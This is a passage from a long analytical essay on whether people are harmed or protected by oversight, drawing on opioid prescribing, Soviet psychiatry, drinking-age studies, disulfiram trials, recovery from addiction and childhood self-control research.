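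or 2.7%.

Now suppose that 10% of harmful treatments are invisible to all three, perhaps because they all trust the same journal article. Each still misses 30% overall, so each must miss a smaller share, *x*, of the other 90%:

$$0.10+0.90x=0.30,\qquad x\approx0.222$$

If the three make independent mistakes about those other treatments, the share that gets past all of them is

$$0.10+0.90\times0.222^3\approx0.10+0.01=0.11$$

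or about 11%, four times as much as before.

An inspector who tested the relative, the doctor and the board separately would find a 30% miss rate in both situations, so couldn't tell them apart. Adding a fourth check with the same weaknesses would reduce the 2.7% to 0.8%, but the 11% only to about 10%. Halving the share of invisible cases would reduce the 11% to less than 7%, even if each of the three checks still missed 30% overall. A check is therefore most useful if it relies on evidence that the others lack. Robin's comparison had such evidence because it included people who had not had the operation.

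### How doctors spread opioid addiction

In the 19th century, Americans could get opioids without seeing a doctor, and many became dependent. Federal laws then reduced opioid use, and regulators tightened the rules again after a second surge in the 1960s. *Kratom Use Within the Context of the Evolving Opioid Crisis* reports that this restraint lasted until the mid-1990s, when companies began to market opioids aggressively and regulators loosened the rules.

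In 1996 Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, had approved a label stating that slow absorption was believed to make the drug less liable to abuse. Doctors also cited a five-sentence letter from 1980 that reported only four cases of addiction among nearly 12,000 hospital patients who had received opioids. The letter didn't cover people who took the drugs at home for months. In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues found that 72% of the 608 publications citing the letter used it as evidence that addiction was rare. *Effect Of A “No Superuser Opioid Prescription” Policy On ED Visits* describes how the veterans' health service and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, were also urging doctors to take pain more seriously.

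Patients normally need a doctor's approval to get prescription opioids, so doctors, who were supposed to prevent harm, became its main source. Guy, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Vital Signs*, report that the amount prescribed peaked in 2010 at the equivalent of 782 milligrams of morphine per person, enough to give every American 30 milligrams a day for almost four weeks. In 2015 it was still about three times as high as in 1999. Deaths involving opioid painkillers rose from about 4,000 in 1999 to more than 16,000 in 2010. Mack, Jones and Paulozzi (2013), in *Vital Signs*, report that these deaths increased fivefold among women and 3.6 times among men.

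It is hard to say who first noticed the harm from prescription opioids. In 2000 Jay McCloskey, the federal prosecutor in Maine, warned the state's doctors about OxyContin abuse, and Art Van Zee, a doctor in rural Virginia, complained to Purdue. Some of the earliest systematic evidence came from Washington State's insurance scheme for injured workers. In 2005 its medical director, Gary Franklin, and his colleagues reported 32 deaths that were definitely or probably due to accidental opioid overdoses. The scheme paid for workers' prescriptions and also handled claims when they died, so its records could link the two, whereas a doctor might have noticed only that a patient had stopped coming.

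Washington issued guidance on high doses in 2007. That year, a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction, and the company and three executives agreed to pay about $634 million. Prescribing kept rising nationally for another three years. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued its guidelines for chronic pain in 2016, sixteen years after McCloskey's warning. The number of prescriptions per person peaked in 2012 and had fallen 44% by 2020, according to *Opioid prescriptions for individuals receiving workers’ compensation in Michigan*.

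*Recent changes in trends of opioid overdose deaths in North America* reports that American consumption of prescription opioids fell by about 10% between 2012 and 2015, but opioid deaths rose by 68% between 2014 and 2017. Many people had turned to heroin, and dealers were increasingly selling fentanyl. By prescribing less, doctors were correcting their own mistake, which may have kept some new patients from becoming addicted but did little for people who were already dependent. Some doctors cut those patients off too fast, and in 2019 the FDA warned that sudden withdrawal could lead to severe pain and suicide.

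### Soviet psychiatry and dissent

The Soviet Union banned lobotomy in December 1950, while American and British surgeons were still performing thousands of operations. Some Soviet psychiatrists had argued that the injury to the patient outweighed any improvement in behaviour. But *Banning the Soviet Lobotomy* (2017) also describes psychiatrists competing for control of institutions, who attacked their rivals with Communist Party slogans. The party then made lobotomy a target of its campaign against Western influence. Political pressure helped to produce this good decision and, later, terrible ones.

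The Moscow psychiatrist Andrei Snezhnevsky defined schizophrenia so broadly that it included "sluggish schizophrenia", which could appear as minor personality changes without psychosis. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* explains that this definition allowed psychiatrists to declare critics of the state legally incompetent. In *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia*, Van Voren (2021) writes that the group of psychiatrists who dominated the profession caused the forced hospitalization of thousands of dissenters.

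Guardians who steal from the people they control also serve themselves, but here the state and its doctors worked together. Making each layer more accurate would not have helped, because informers, psychiatrists and courts that were better at identifying dissidents would have locked up more of them. Some of the psychiatrists may have sincerely believed in the diagnosis, since *„Was uns Schizophrenie heisst …“* (Schacht, 2023) shows that the concept changed within a profession cut off from foreign experts. Their sincerity would not have protected a dissident who met the definition.

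Foreign psychiatrists were freer to object. The World Psychiatric Association argued over the abuse from 1971, and the Soviet society withdrew in 1983 rather than face expulsion. *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* recounts that the society returned on conditions in 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev was reforming the country by then, so it is hard to tell how much the foreign pressure achieved. The association may also have forgotten the lesson, since Van Voren complains that in 2021 it congratulated Anatoly Smulevich, one of the main researchers on sluggish schizophrenia, on his 90th birthday and praised his work.

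### What corrected the correctors

Outcome records helped only when somebody kept them for long enough and compared them with something. Moniz kept records, but he followed some patients for only a few weeks and judged his own results. Washington's insurer had less reason to defend opioid prescribing than Moniz had to defend his operation, and deaths are harder to explain away than changes in personality.

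Critics were often right long before anyone acted. Sobral Cid, who knew the patients, objected to leucotomy within a year of the first operation. But he had no other treatment to offer, and neither did most of the doctors who read Moniz's reports. Chlorpromazine let doctors stop using lobotomy and still treat their patients. Doctors who stopped prescribing opioids for chronic pain had no equally convenient substitute, which may help explain why that correction was slow and sometimes cruel.

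Courts and legislatures mostly acted late. In 1973 a Michigan court ruled that a man confined by the state could not validly consent to experimental brain surgery, and Congress passed a law on research ethics the following year. Both came long after most lobotomies had been performed. Lawsuits over opioids also came after much of the damage, but they forced companies to hand over internal documents, which no doctor or patient could have demanded.

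Comparisons between countries could have raised doubts sooner. By one estimate, Scandinavian hospitals lobotomized 2.5 times as many people per head as American ones. Scandinavians were unlikely to need the operation so much more often, so the difference probably depended largely on doctors' habits. Around 2010, Americans consumed almost twice as much prescription opioid per head as Canadians, though Canada was a poor standard of safety because its own consumption had tripled since 2001.

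### Would people do better alone?

People can't lobotomize themselves, and few could obtain months of OxyContin without a doctor. An institution can therefore do more harm to the people it supervises than they would do to themselves, and it can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. This is a strong reason to limit what correctors may do, especially when they can't undo the effects.

Institutions that admit and repair their mistakes may still do better than individuals on their own. Nineteenth-century Americans became dependent on opioids with little involvement from gatekeepers. Someone who dies of an overdose also can't learn from it, but an insurer that counts these deaths can warn other patients' doctors.

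To test this, researchers would have to compare people with and without a form of oversight over several decades. A study of prescription rules that began in 2012, when prescribing had started to fall, would make the rules look far too good. Researchers would also have to count the harm done by the overseers and the people in pain who couldn't get a drug that would have helped them. It would also help to know whether hospitals that track patients for years and publish the results abandon harmful treatments sooner than other hospitals. If the hospitals that track patients don't, there is less reason to trust that institutions will repair their errors before a rival treatment or a lawsuit forces them to.

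## How do people fare when oversight is added or taken away?

A birthday, a divorce or a posting overseas can change how closely other people watch someone, and a trial can assign someone to watch participants for a few months. Researchers can't take away people's doctors, spouses and laws for decades to see who survives, so these cases come closest to an experiment on how much people depend on oversight. In most of them, though, something else changed too.

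### Turning 21

On the day before her 21st birthday, an American can't legally buy a beer. The next day she can, although her parents, her job and her good sense are the same as before. If deaths rise suddenly at exactly that age, the end of the restriction is the likeliest cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Böckerman, Haapanen and Jepsen (2025), in *Coming of Age*, used it in Finland and fitted a line to the death rate on each side of the birthday:

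$$Y=\alpha+\beta D+\gamma A+\delta(A\times D)+\varepsilon$$

Here *Y* is the death rate, *A* is age in months counted from the birthday, and *D* is 0 before the birthday and 1 after it. The death rate just before the birthday is α, and the jump at the birthday is β. The terms with γ and δ let the rate change with age, with a different slope on each side of the birthday, and ε is random error.

*The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2007) found that deaths among Americans jump by 9% at age 21, the legal drinking age. Deaths in road accidents rise by 14%, suicides by 15%, and deaths from alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related causes by 30%. Young adults also drink on 21% more days. If the extra drinking days account for all the extra deaths, then 10% more drinking days lead to about 4.3% more deaths (10 × 9/21), the figure Carpenter and Dobkin gave when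 they published the study in 2009.

Deaths during birthday celebrations can't explain all of the rise at 21, because Angrist and Pischke (2015), in the textbook *Mastering 'Metrics*, describe it as sustained. Many people also leave college or start full-time work at about 21, as *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use* points out, but they don't all do so on their birthdays. DeSimone (2017), in *Alcohol-Induced Deaths and the Minimum Legal Drinking Age*, found that between 2007 and 2015, deaths caused directly by alcohol still rose by 30% to 50% at 21, with no consistent jump at other ages from 17 to 25. Suicides no longer rose significantly, so that part of the original finding is less certain. However, *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* cites a separate estimate that the higher drinking age prevents 600 suicides a year.

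Evidence from Finland suggests that at least some of the protection from a higher drinking age lasts, so the law may do more than postpone these deaths until inexperienced drinkers start. Finland lowered its limit from 21 to 18 in 1969, and Böckerman and colleagues describe a study of people on either side of the change. Those who could not buy alcohol until 20 or 21 had less alcohol-related illness and death in the long term. In 2008, however, a group of American college presidents argued that people aged 18 to 20 would drink less dangerously if they could do it legally.

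A 9% rise also means that most 21-year-olds would have survived without this law. But many Americans drink before they are 21, so the rise may understate the effect of a well-enforced limit.

In Finland, people can buy beer and wine and also drive a car from age 18, so the 27% rise in men's deaths at that age may not be due to alcohol alone. When Böckerman and colleagues accounted for driving licences, the increase in hospital stays after traffic accidents shrank by a little over a fifth. They couldn't make the same adjustment for deaths because their licence records covered only people still alive in 2017. The 20th birthday, when Finns can buy spirits from shops, is a cleaner test. Men's deaths overall didn't clearly rise then, but alcohol-related deaths rose by about 40%.

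*Breaking the Link Between Legal Access to Alcohol and Motor Vehicle Accidents* (Lindo, Siminski and Yerokhin) found that in New South Wales, legal access to alcohol greatly increased drinking and hospital stays for alcohol abuse but had no detectable effect on road accidents. Australian states are unusually strict about drink-driving. If that is the reason, traffic policing replaced some of the protection that came from shopkeepers refusing to sell alcohol to people under the legal age, but it couldn't protect people who drank dangerously at home.

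### Losing a husband or wife

A spouse sees far more than a shopkeeper does, so separation should be a stronger test of the theory that spouses restrain each other's habits. *Breaking Bonds, Changing Habits* (Tilstra and Kapelle, 2025) used yearly surveys of 13,296 married Australians, 1,376 of whom separated over about two decades, and compared each person with themselves at other times.

In the year people separated from their partners, their chance of smoking rose by about six percentage points and their chance of drinking regularly by about five. Both had begun to rise before the separation. Drinking returned to its old level after five years or more, and smoking after eight or more.

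If people drink more because nobody is watching them, drinking should rise when a spouse leaves, especially among men, since wives do more of the watching. In Umberson's American panel, drinking increased about six times as much for men as for women after a marriage ended. But in Australia women's drinking rose much more than men's, and men were soon less likely to drink regularly than when they were married. "Regular" drinking included even people who drank only monthly, which hardly counts as self-damage. Binge drinking, a better measure of harm, rose in the years before the separation and didn't rise further when the spouse left.

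This looks more like a response to stress than to the loss of a monitor. Separation brings quarrels, loneliness and money trouble, which often start while the couple still live together. But an estranged wife may stop caring how much her husband drinks long before she moves out, or she may leave because he drinks. Just under 40% of the people who separated later found a new partner, and those who did were more likely to quit smoking, but not drinking. The new partner may have persuaded them, or people who were getting their lives in order may have found it easier both to quit and to meet someone.

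Studying bereavement avoids one of these problems, since a wife's taking up smoking doesn't usually cause her husband's death. *Effects of divorce and widowhood on subsequent health behaviours and outcomes* (Ding, Gale and colleagues, 2021) followed 33,184 married Australians with an average age of almost 60. Those who had recently divorced were more likely to smoke and to be distressed. The links with widowhood were similar but weaker, and the links with both divorce and widowhood had mostly faded about five years later. Widowhood brings grief and ends a spouse's monitoring at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. Simpler comparisons of widows with married women are even less informative, because some widows may have picked up their bad habits alongside their husbands, as *Physical activity to overcome the adversity of widowhood* acknowledges.

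Most of these adults evidently didn't need a spouse to keep them from smoking or drinking heavily, and those who got worse tended to recover. This is some evidence that competent adults mainly look after themselves. The evidence would be stronger if the surveys had recorded whether someone else, such as a sister, a doctor or an employer, stepped in.

### Watching someone take a tablet

Disulfiram is a drug that makes drinking alcohol unpleasant. It blocks an enzyme the body uses to break down alcohol, so a toxic by-product called acetaldehyde builds up, and the drinker flushes, vomits and feels their heart race. The drug works mainly because patients fear this reaction. But a patient who wants to drink can stop taking the tablets and wait for the effect to wear off, so some clinics ask a relative, a friend or a nurse to watch the patient swallow them.

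Skinner, Lahmek and colleagues (2014), in *Disulfiram Efficacy in the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence*, combined the results of 22 randomized trials covering 2,414 people. They measured success with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Type of trial | Benefit of disulfiram (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
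|---|---|---|
| Patients knew what they were taking, with a watcher | 0.82 | 0.59 to 1.05 |
| Patients knew what they were taking, without a watcher | 0.26 | −0.02 to 0.53 |
| Patients didn't know whether they had the real drug | 0.01 | −0.29 to 0.32 |

Anyone who might be taking disulfiram has a reason to fear a drink, so the comparison group in the last result was under the same threat, and the result doesn't show that the drug is useless. The result for unsupervised patients is more revealing. In the largest trial, of 605 American veterans, 18.8% of the men on disulfiram stayed sober for the whole year, compared with 19.3% of the others. Only a fifth of those who completed the trial had taken their tablets as instructed.

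Supervision seems to help largely by making sure that patients take disulfiram, rather than by giving them regular contact with somebody who cares whether they drink. In ten of the supervised trials, someone watched the comparison group take its tablets too, and disulfiram still did better in eight. Skinner and colleagues record that in a British trial, patients on disulfiram had 100 sober days in six months, compared with 69 for patients on vitamin C.

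The trials randomly assigned patients to disulfiram but almost never to supervision, which weakens this evidence. The supervised and unsupervised trials took place in different clinics with different patients, and five of the twelve fully supervised trials came from India and reported unusually high success rates of 79% to 90%. Supervised patients also need somebody willing to watch them. *Pharmacoprophylaxis of alcohol dependence* lists being over 40, high motivation and a stable social life among the characteristics that predict success with disulfiram, and people with these characteristics may be easier to supervise.

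A trial that Gerrein and colleagues published in 1973 included only 13 supervised and 13 unsupervised patients on disulfiram. Six of these 26 patients stayed sober for the full eight weeks, compared with two of the 23 who didn't get the drug. The supervised patients also came to the clinic on a different schedule, so supervision wasn't the only difference between the two disulfiram groups.

A man who agrees to take disulfiram in front of his wife every morning is also helping himself. He resembles the people with bipolar disorder who sign self-binding directives, except that he can change his mind any morning. We can't tell from the trials how he would do if she watched him against his will.

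### Coming home from Vietnam

In 1971 the American government feared that soldiers would bring heroin addiction home from Vietnam, and the sociologist Lee Robins began to study what happened to them. About 45% had used opium or heroin there, according to *Beyond America's War on Drugs*, and about a fifth of all the soldiers said they had been addicted. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* reports that only 5% of those who had been addicted in Vietnam remained addicted in their first year home.

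Addicts who went through treatment in the United States did far worse. According to 1943 figures in *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder*, only 13% of voluntary patients at the federal hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, were abstinent six months after leaving. Many of them had presumably gone back to the places where they used to take drugs, whereas the soldiers had left those places behind overseas.

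The contrast is strong evidence that surroundings matter, but it provides little evidence about oversight. An army supervises its soldiers more closely than almost any employer, and nearly half of these soldiers took opiates anyway. When they flew home, they left behind the war, the boredom, their drug-taking friends and a supply of heroin so cheap and pure that they could smoke it. They also went back to parents, wives and jobs. Any of these changes could have stopped them, and some, such as the price of heroin at home, don't depend on anybody watching. The army did test soldiers' urine before they left and hold back those who failed. That got them off heroin before the flight, but it can't explain why they stayed off it for a year.

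Soldiers who kept using opiates after returning home were more likely to have taken drugs before they enlisted, according to *Military veterans with mental health problems*. Most of the Lexington patients had become addicted in ordinary American life, so they were probably more vulnerable than young men who had first tried heroin in a war.

The Lexington figures give a better clue about oversight. Among the patients, 27% of those on probation and 31% of those on parole were abstinent, at least twice the rate among volunteers. Someone who expects a visit from a parole officer has a reason to stay off heroin. But most of the volunteers left the hospital before completing treatment, so the parolees may have done better because they had more treatment.

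### Recovering without treatment

National surveys provide the best evidence that people can stop damaging themselves without professional help. The psychologist Gene Heyman points out in *Addiction and Choice* (2013) that in every national survey of mental health in the United States, most people who had ever been dependent on an illegal drug had stopped being dependent by age 30. *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* (Satel and Lilienfeld, 2014) cites two later surveys in which 77% and 86% of people who had once been addicted to drugs or alcohol reported no problems in the past year.

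Many people recover from alcohol or drug problems without formal help. *Alcohol Abuse and Smoking* describes a Canadian survey in which 77.5% of 446 people who had recovered from alcohol problems had received no formal help. *The UK National Recovery Survey* (Day, Manitsa and colleagues, 2024) found that 5% of adults in Britain had overcome a drug or alcohol problem, and about half of them had used treatment, a mutual-help group or another recovery service.

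Heyman concludes that addiction is a disorder of choice, and that addicts can stop and mostly do once the drug's harms start to outweigh its benefits. On this view, doctors are pessimistic because they see the hardest cases. Satel and Lilienfeld put relapse among treated patients at 40% to 60% and note that people with a current addiction are more likely than those who have recovered to have other psychiatric disorders.

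Surveys can miss people who are in prison, homeless or dead, which would make recovery look more common than it is. Heyman thinks too few people are missed to change the overall picture. He may be right about drugs in general, but this is less convincing for heroin. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* describes 581 men whom California had committed to treatment in the 1960s. When researchers traced them 33 years later, 56% of those they tested had no opioids in their urine, but these men made up only 23% of the original group, since many of the others had died. The Australian cohort in *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* did better. The share who had used heroin in the past month fell from 98.7% to 24.4% over 18 to 20 years, though all of the improvement came in the first 11 years.

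A more serious objection is that people without treatment still have oversight. A 28-year-old who gives up cocaine may never have seen a doctor about it, but his girlfriend may have threatened to leave, his manager may have noticed that he was missing work on Mondays, and the police may have stopped his car. A survey that covers only treatment counts him as recovering on his own.

Heyman's evidence fits this objection quite well. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* summarizes the studies he relies on, which show that addicts cut down when drug use has bad consequences. In one study, a clinic paid cocaine users to stay off the drug, and they abstained for longer than those in a 12-step programme. This is good evidence that addicts can respond to incentives, but somebody at the clinic had to check that the patients were clean before paying them. In ordinary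 life, a girlfriend or a manager often does the checking.

The objection has limits too, because a hangover or an empty bank account can discourage drinking without anyone's supervision, and many people with patient wives and good jobs keep drinking. To find out how much the pressure matters, a survey would have to ask who else knew about the problem and what they did, then compare equally dependent people who were under different amounts of pressure. How to divide the credit between a person and the people around them is partly a philosophical question, but it also depends on facts that these surveys haven't yet collected.

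### People who cannot feel pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain. They lack an internal protection that everyone else in this section had, so their cases show how much other people can do to replace it.

*Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a Turkish boy whose family discovered his insensitivity to pain at 15 months, when hot liquid burned his face, neck and body and he seemed to feel nothing. He later fractured his skull several times by hitting his head. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain without Anhidrosis* describes a four-year-old in the United Arab Emirates who pulled out his own milk teeth, and notes that children with the disorder chew their tongues, lips and fingers even when their parents protect them from outside dangers. Children with one form of the disorder also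 can't sweat, so they overheat. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain and Anhidrosis With Orthopedic and Self‐Injury Complications* (Amin, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-year-old with this form who had repeated fevers and a broken thigh bone.

Parents and doctors have to look for damage that the child won't report. Parents check the child's hands, feet, mouth and eyes for injuries, and test the bath water. Dentists can fit guards or smooth sharp teeth. Doctors rely on X-rays and other scans because these children's fractures and joint injuries often follow minor knocks and go unrecognized, as *Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children* explains. A child may keep walking on an untreated fracture, which can lead to severe disability.

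This substitute for pain is slow and incomplete. *Neglected painless wounds in a child with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Akhaddar and Malih, 2014) describes a 13-year-old boy in Marrakech whose mother brought him in with neglected wounds on his toes. He had already lost a toe and the end of a finger. He could presumably see that his foot was injured and understand that this was bad. *Case Study of a Rare Genetic Disorder* notes that some forms of the disorder are associated with intellectual disability, but his mental development was normal, so that doesn't seem to explain his injuries.

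Adults can learn to inspect themselves and to avoid hot stoves, but nobody seems to have measured how well this works. The Turkish boy's aunt, who has the same condition, has damaged joints. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a different mutation that leaves her almost free of pain, was in her sixties when doctors identified it. She often noticed that she had burned herself only when she smelled it, and a badly worn hip had not bothered her. She had a job and a family, so a person can live a fairly normal life with little pain, though her condition is milder than the Turkish family's. Published cases overrepresent people who end up in hospital.

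The surgeon Paul Brand tried to build an artificial alarm for people who had lost feeling in their hands and feet, mainly through leprosy. His team put pressure sensors in gloves and socks and connected them to a buzzer, and later to a device that gave an electric shock. Patients ignored the buzzer, and some switched off the shock before doing something that would trigger it. They understood what the alarm was for and had agreed to wear it. Brand concluded that an alarm has to hurt and be out of the patient's control.

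### Which cases isolate oversight best?

The table ranks the six cases by how little else changed along with the oversight.

| Rank | Case | What happened to oversight | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21st birthday | A legal restriction ended overnight | Birthday celebrations, for a few days |
| 2 | Supervised disulfiram | Someone watched each dose | Different patients and clinics |
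| 3 | Separation and bereavement | A spouse left or died | Stress, grief, money, earlier quarrels |
| 4 | Return from Vietnam | Families replaced officers | Supply of heroin, friends, the end of the war |
| 5 | Recovery without treatment | Surveys didn't measure it | Age, jobs, partners, the law |
| 6 | Insensitivity to pain | Parents and doctors added more | The missing alarm itself |

The Pittsburgh comparison of strict and lenient doctors would rank just below the drinking-age birthday in how well it isolates the effect of oversight, because chance largely decided which doctor a patient saw. It had the opposite result, since the extra intervention apparently did harm. So the two best-isolated cases don't consistently show that more oversight is safer, and there is no reason to expect a drinking age and a locked ward to have the same effect.

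The birthday comparison measures the effect of a rule that applies to everyone of a certain age, and its enforcers don't have to notice that a particular person is in trouble. Supervised disulfiram is closer to the oversight a wife or a nurse provides, but the evidence is weaker. A trial could provide stronger evidence by giving every patient the drug and randomly assigning some of them a person to watch them take it. Gerrein's team tried something close to that with 26 patients in 1973, and we would learn more about oversight from a trial with several hundred than from anything else in the table.

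## Does the ability to cope belong to the person or to the surroundings?

If a large trial showed that patients on disulfiram stay sober far more often when a relative watches them swallow it, we still wouldn't know how much of this was due to the relative and how much to the patients, who cooperated every morning. We can make the question more precise by comparing the same person under different oversight, and different people under the same oversight.

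### Dividing the credit

The table gives invented figures for the chance that someone seriously damages themselves in a given year.

| | Without oversight | With oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Without self-restraint | 40% | 20% |
| With self-restraint | 8% | 2% |

Together, self-restraint and oversight reduce the risk by 38 percentage points, from 40% to 2%. If we add oversight first, it removes 20 points and self-restraint removes the other 18. If we add self-restraint first, it removes 32 points and oversight removes the other 6. Oversight therefore accounts for 53% of the reduction if added first and 16% if added second.

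A common compromise, the Shapley value, averages the two orders:

$$\text{oversight}=\frac{20+6}{2}=13,\qquad \text{self-restraint}=\frac{32+18}{2}=25$$

These add up to 38, as they should. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* applies the same idea to lawsuits where a court must divide a loss among several wrongdoers. A court needs a single answer, and averaging at least doesn't favour whoever comes first on the list, but it doesn't reveal a true share that neither order showed.

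To see why, imagine 100 people who have both protections. In the simplest case that fits the table, 60 of them would have been fine with neither. Another 18 needed self-restraint, 6 needed oversight, and 14 would have been fine with either one. The last 2 harm themselves despite having both. Credit is in dispute only for the 14. The Shapley value credits seven of them to each protection, although either protection would have been enough for all 14.

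The economist Jason Weitze recommends giving a range instead, arguing in *Causal Attribution Bounds* (2025) that each cause should get credit for its individual effect and that any division of their joint effect is defensible. In this example, oversight would get 6 to 20 points and self-restraint 18 to 32. The range shrinks to a single number only if the causes have no joint effect.

Whether oversight helps one person more than another depends on how the benefit is measured. It lowers risk by 20 percentage points for the person without self-restraint and by only 6 for the self-restrained person. But the self-restrained person benefits more proportionally, because oversight removes three-quarters of their risk and half of the other person's.

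It is harder for a wife to know whether she saved her own husband. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of question, about what caused something that has already happened, from the usual question about what effect a cause will have. The four percentages can't answer her question because they would be the same if 12 people needed self-restraint, 20 could have managed with either protection, 6 needed both at once, and there was nobody for whom only oversight would have worked.

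Weitze points out that many practical decisions don't require dividing the credit between the person and the surroundings. A clinic with one nurse and two patients can see from the table that visiting the patient without self-restraint will prevent more harm. But the clinic needs all four numbers, and in real life the number for people without any oversight is usually missing.

### Children with good self-control

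Long-term studies of children provide the main evidence that coping belongs to the person. The best known has followed 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Parents, teachers and observers rated the children on traits such as acting without thinking, giving up easily and struggling to wait their turn. Duke University's *A gradient of childhood-self control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (2011), a summary by the research team, reports that children with less self-control had worse health at age 32. They were also more often dependent on tobacco, alcohol or other drugs, even after accounting for IQ and social class.

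According to the British magazine The Psychologist, 27% of the least self-controlled fifth of the children had serious health problems as adults, compared with 11% of the most self-controlled fifth. The shares with criminal convictions were 43% and 13%. Outcomes also varied with self-control among children in the middle of the range, so a few very troubled children can't account for the pattern.

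*Childhood self-control forecasts the pace of midlife aging* (2021) later followed the Dunedin group to age 45. *Childhood Self-Control Predicts Smoking Throughout Life* (Daly, Egan and colleagues, 2016) used teachers' ratings of 21,132 British children to predict who would smoke as adults, up to age 55 in one group. In a commentary on the Dunedin study, the psychologist Angela Duckworth (2011) concluded that the capacity to govern ourselves has "profound benefits across every major domain of life functioning".

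The Dunedin team also studied about 500 pairs of non-identical British twins. Because twins share a home and parents, comparing them comes closer to keeping the surroundings the same while the person varies. The twin with less self-control at five was more likely than the other to have started smoking by 12. But parents may treat twins differently, for example by keeping a closer eye on the wilder one.

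A second New Zealand study makes it less clear that self-control is what matters. In *Childhood self-control and adult outcomes*, Fergusson, Boden and Horwood followed children born in Christchurch in 1977 and at first found much the same pattern. By age 30, 50.3% of the least self-controlled fifth had been dependent on nicotine, compared with 17.8% of the most self-controlled fifth. But after they accounted for sex, IQ, social class and childhood conduct problems, such as aggression and defiance, only four of the 14 outcomes still had a statistically significant link with self-control: violent offending, welfare dependence, income and getting a degree. None of these is self-damage in the sense used here.

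This adjustment may go too far. Conduct problems and poor self-control went together so closely (a correlation of −0.76) that statistics can hardly separate them, and one may cause the other. The links with nicotine and alcohol also shrank but did not disappear. Still, 35.1% of the most self-controlled fifth had an alcohol disorder at some point, so good self-control in childhood does not guarantee that a person will avoid one.

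The ratings also partly measure how much oversight a child needs. *Early Childhood* (Moffitt, 2022), a presentation by one of the leaders of the Dunedin study, includes needing constant attention and motivation from an adult in its description of low self-control. Counting this as a lack of self-control is sensible, but it means that part of the finding may be that people who needed a lot of watching as children still need it as adults.

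Almost all the children in these studies also had parents, teachers and doctors. A researcher who saw only the right-hand column of the invented table would find that self-restraint reduces the risk from 20% to 2%, and might conclude that it provides nearly all the protection. The researcher would miss that both kinds of people would be in more danger without oversight. If everyone has similar oversight, it can't explain the differences between them, no matter how many of them it protects.

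The same problem affects estimates of how far self-control is inherited. *A novel hypothesis on the relationship between maternal education and obesity* cites an analysis of twin studies that put the genetic part at 60%. This is a share of the differences between people in a particular set of conditions, not a share of any one person's self-control. *Overemphasizing individual differences and overlooking systemic factors reinforces educational inequality* points out that heritability estimates change with the environment. It also cites research in which preschoolers' ability to wait for a treat no longer predicted their later school results once the researchers accounted for social support.

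These studies are still evidence against the idea that the ability to cope depends almost entirely on surroundings, because people who grew up in the same city, or even the same home, fared very differently. They provide much less evidence about how the most self-controlled people would do if nobody were looking out for them.

### The extended will

In *Procrastination and the Extended Will* (2009), the philosophers Joseph Heath and Joel Anderson argue that people control themselves largely by arranging their surroundings so that they seldom have to resist temptation, rather than by sheer willpower. They liken this to doing arithmetic on paper. Most of us need paper to multiply 43 by 87, but we don't usually conclude that we can't multiply.

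Their account starts from the way people overvalue whatever is close at hand. Psychologists often describe this with a formula for how much a reward of size *A* seems to be worth when it is *D* days away:

$$V=\frac{A}{1+kD}$$

The number *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1, and a man rates getting drunk on Friday as worth 4 points and feeling well on Monday as worth 10. On Friday, the drink is worth the full 4, but Monday is three days away and worth only 10/(1+3), or 2.5, so he drinks. A week earlier, the drink was worth 4/8, or 0.5, and feeling well on Monday was worth 10/11, or about 0.9, so he would have chosen to stay sober. He understands the consequences equally well on both days, so explaining them again on Friday may not help much, and he would do better to make arrangements the week before.

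He could arrange to play football on Friday evening, leave his bank card at home, or give his wife what Heath and Anderson call a "license to nag". They think people can perform few effective tricks inside their own heads, and many more using objects or other people.

As evidence, Heath and Anderson point to college students, who procrastinate much more in their first two years than the general public. Students' procrastination at college is a poor guide to their working habits elsewhere, which is odd if procrastination is a fixed trait. Heath and Anderson suggest that new students have lost the desk, the routine and the parents that used to keep them working. This is plausible, but students also have unusually distant deadlines, and most are very young.

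Heath and Anderson also cite experiments in which people who had resisted one temptation were worse at resisting the next, but a 2016 replication in 23 laboratories, led by Martin Hagger, found almost no such effect. A 2012 study gives their view better support. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues asked 205 German adults several times a day what they wanted, and people with high self-control reported less conflict between their desires and their goals, and less need to resist. They may have been better at avoiding temptation, as Heath and Anderson would predict, or they may have wanted fewer things that were bad for them.

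If avoiding temptation is a skill, the teachers in Dunedin may partly have been rating it, and the two views are compatible. But the skill is hard to place in the invented table. When a man asks his wife to hold his wages until Saturday, the arrangement depends on both his self-restraint in asking and her oversight in refusing to hand them over on Friday.

However, people don't choose all of their supports. Heath and Anderson mention that British pubs used to close early, buses stopped running and television went off the air, so people went to bed. Nobody had to be clever or disciplined to benefit, so in cases like these more of the credit belongs to the surroundings. Such arrangements are easier to abolish than to create, and people with the fewest resources of their own suffer most when they disappear.

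### Learning to govern oneself from other people

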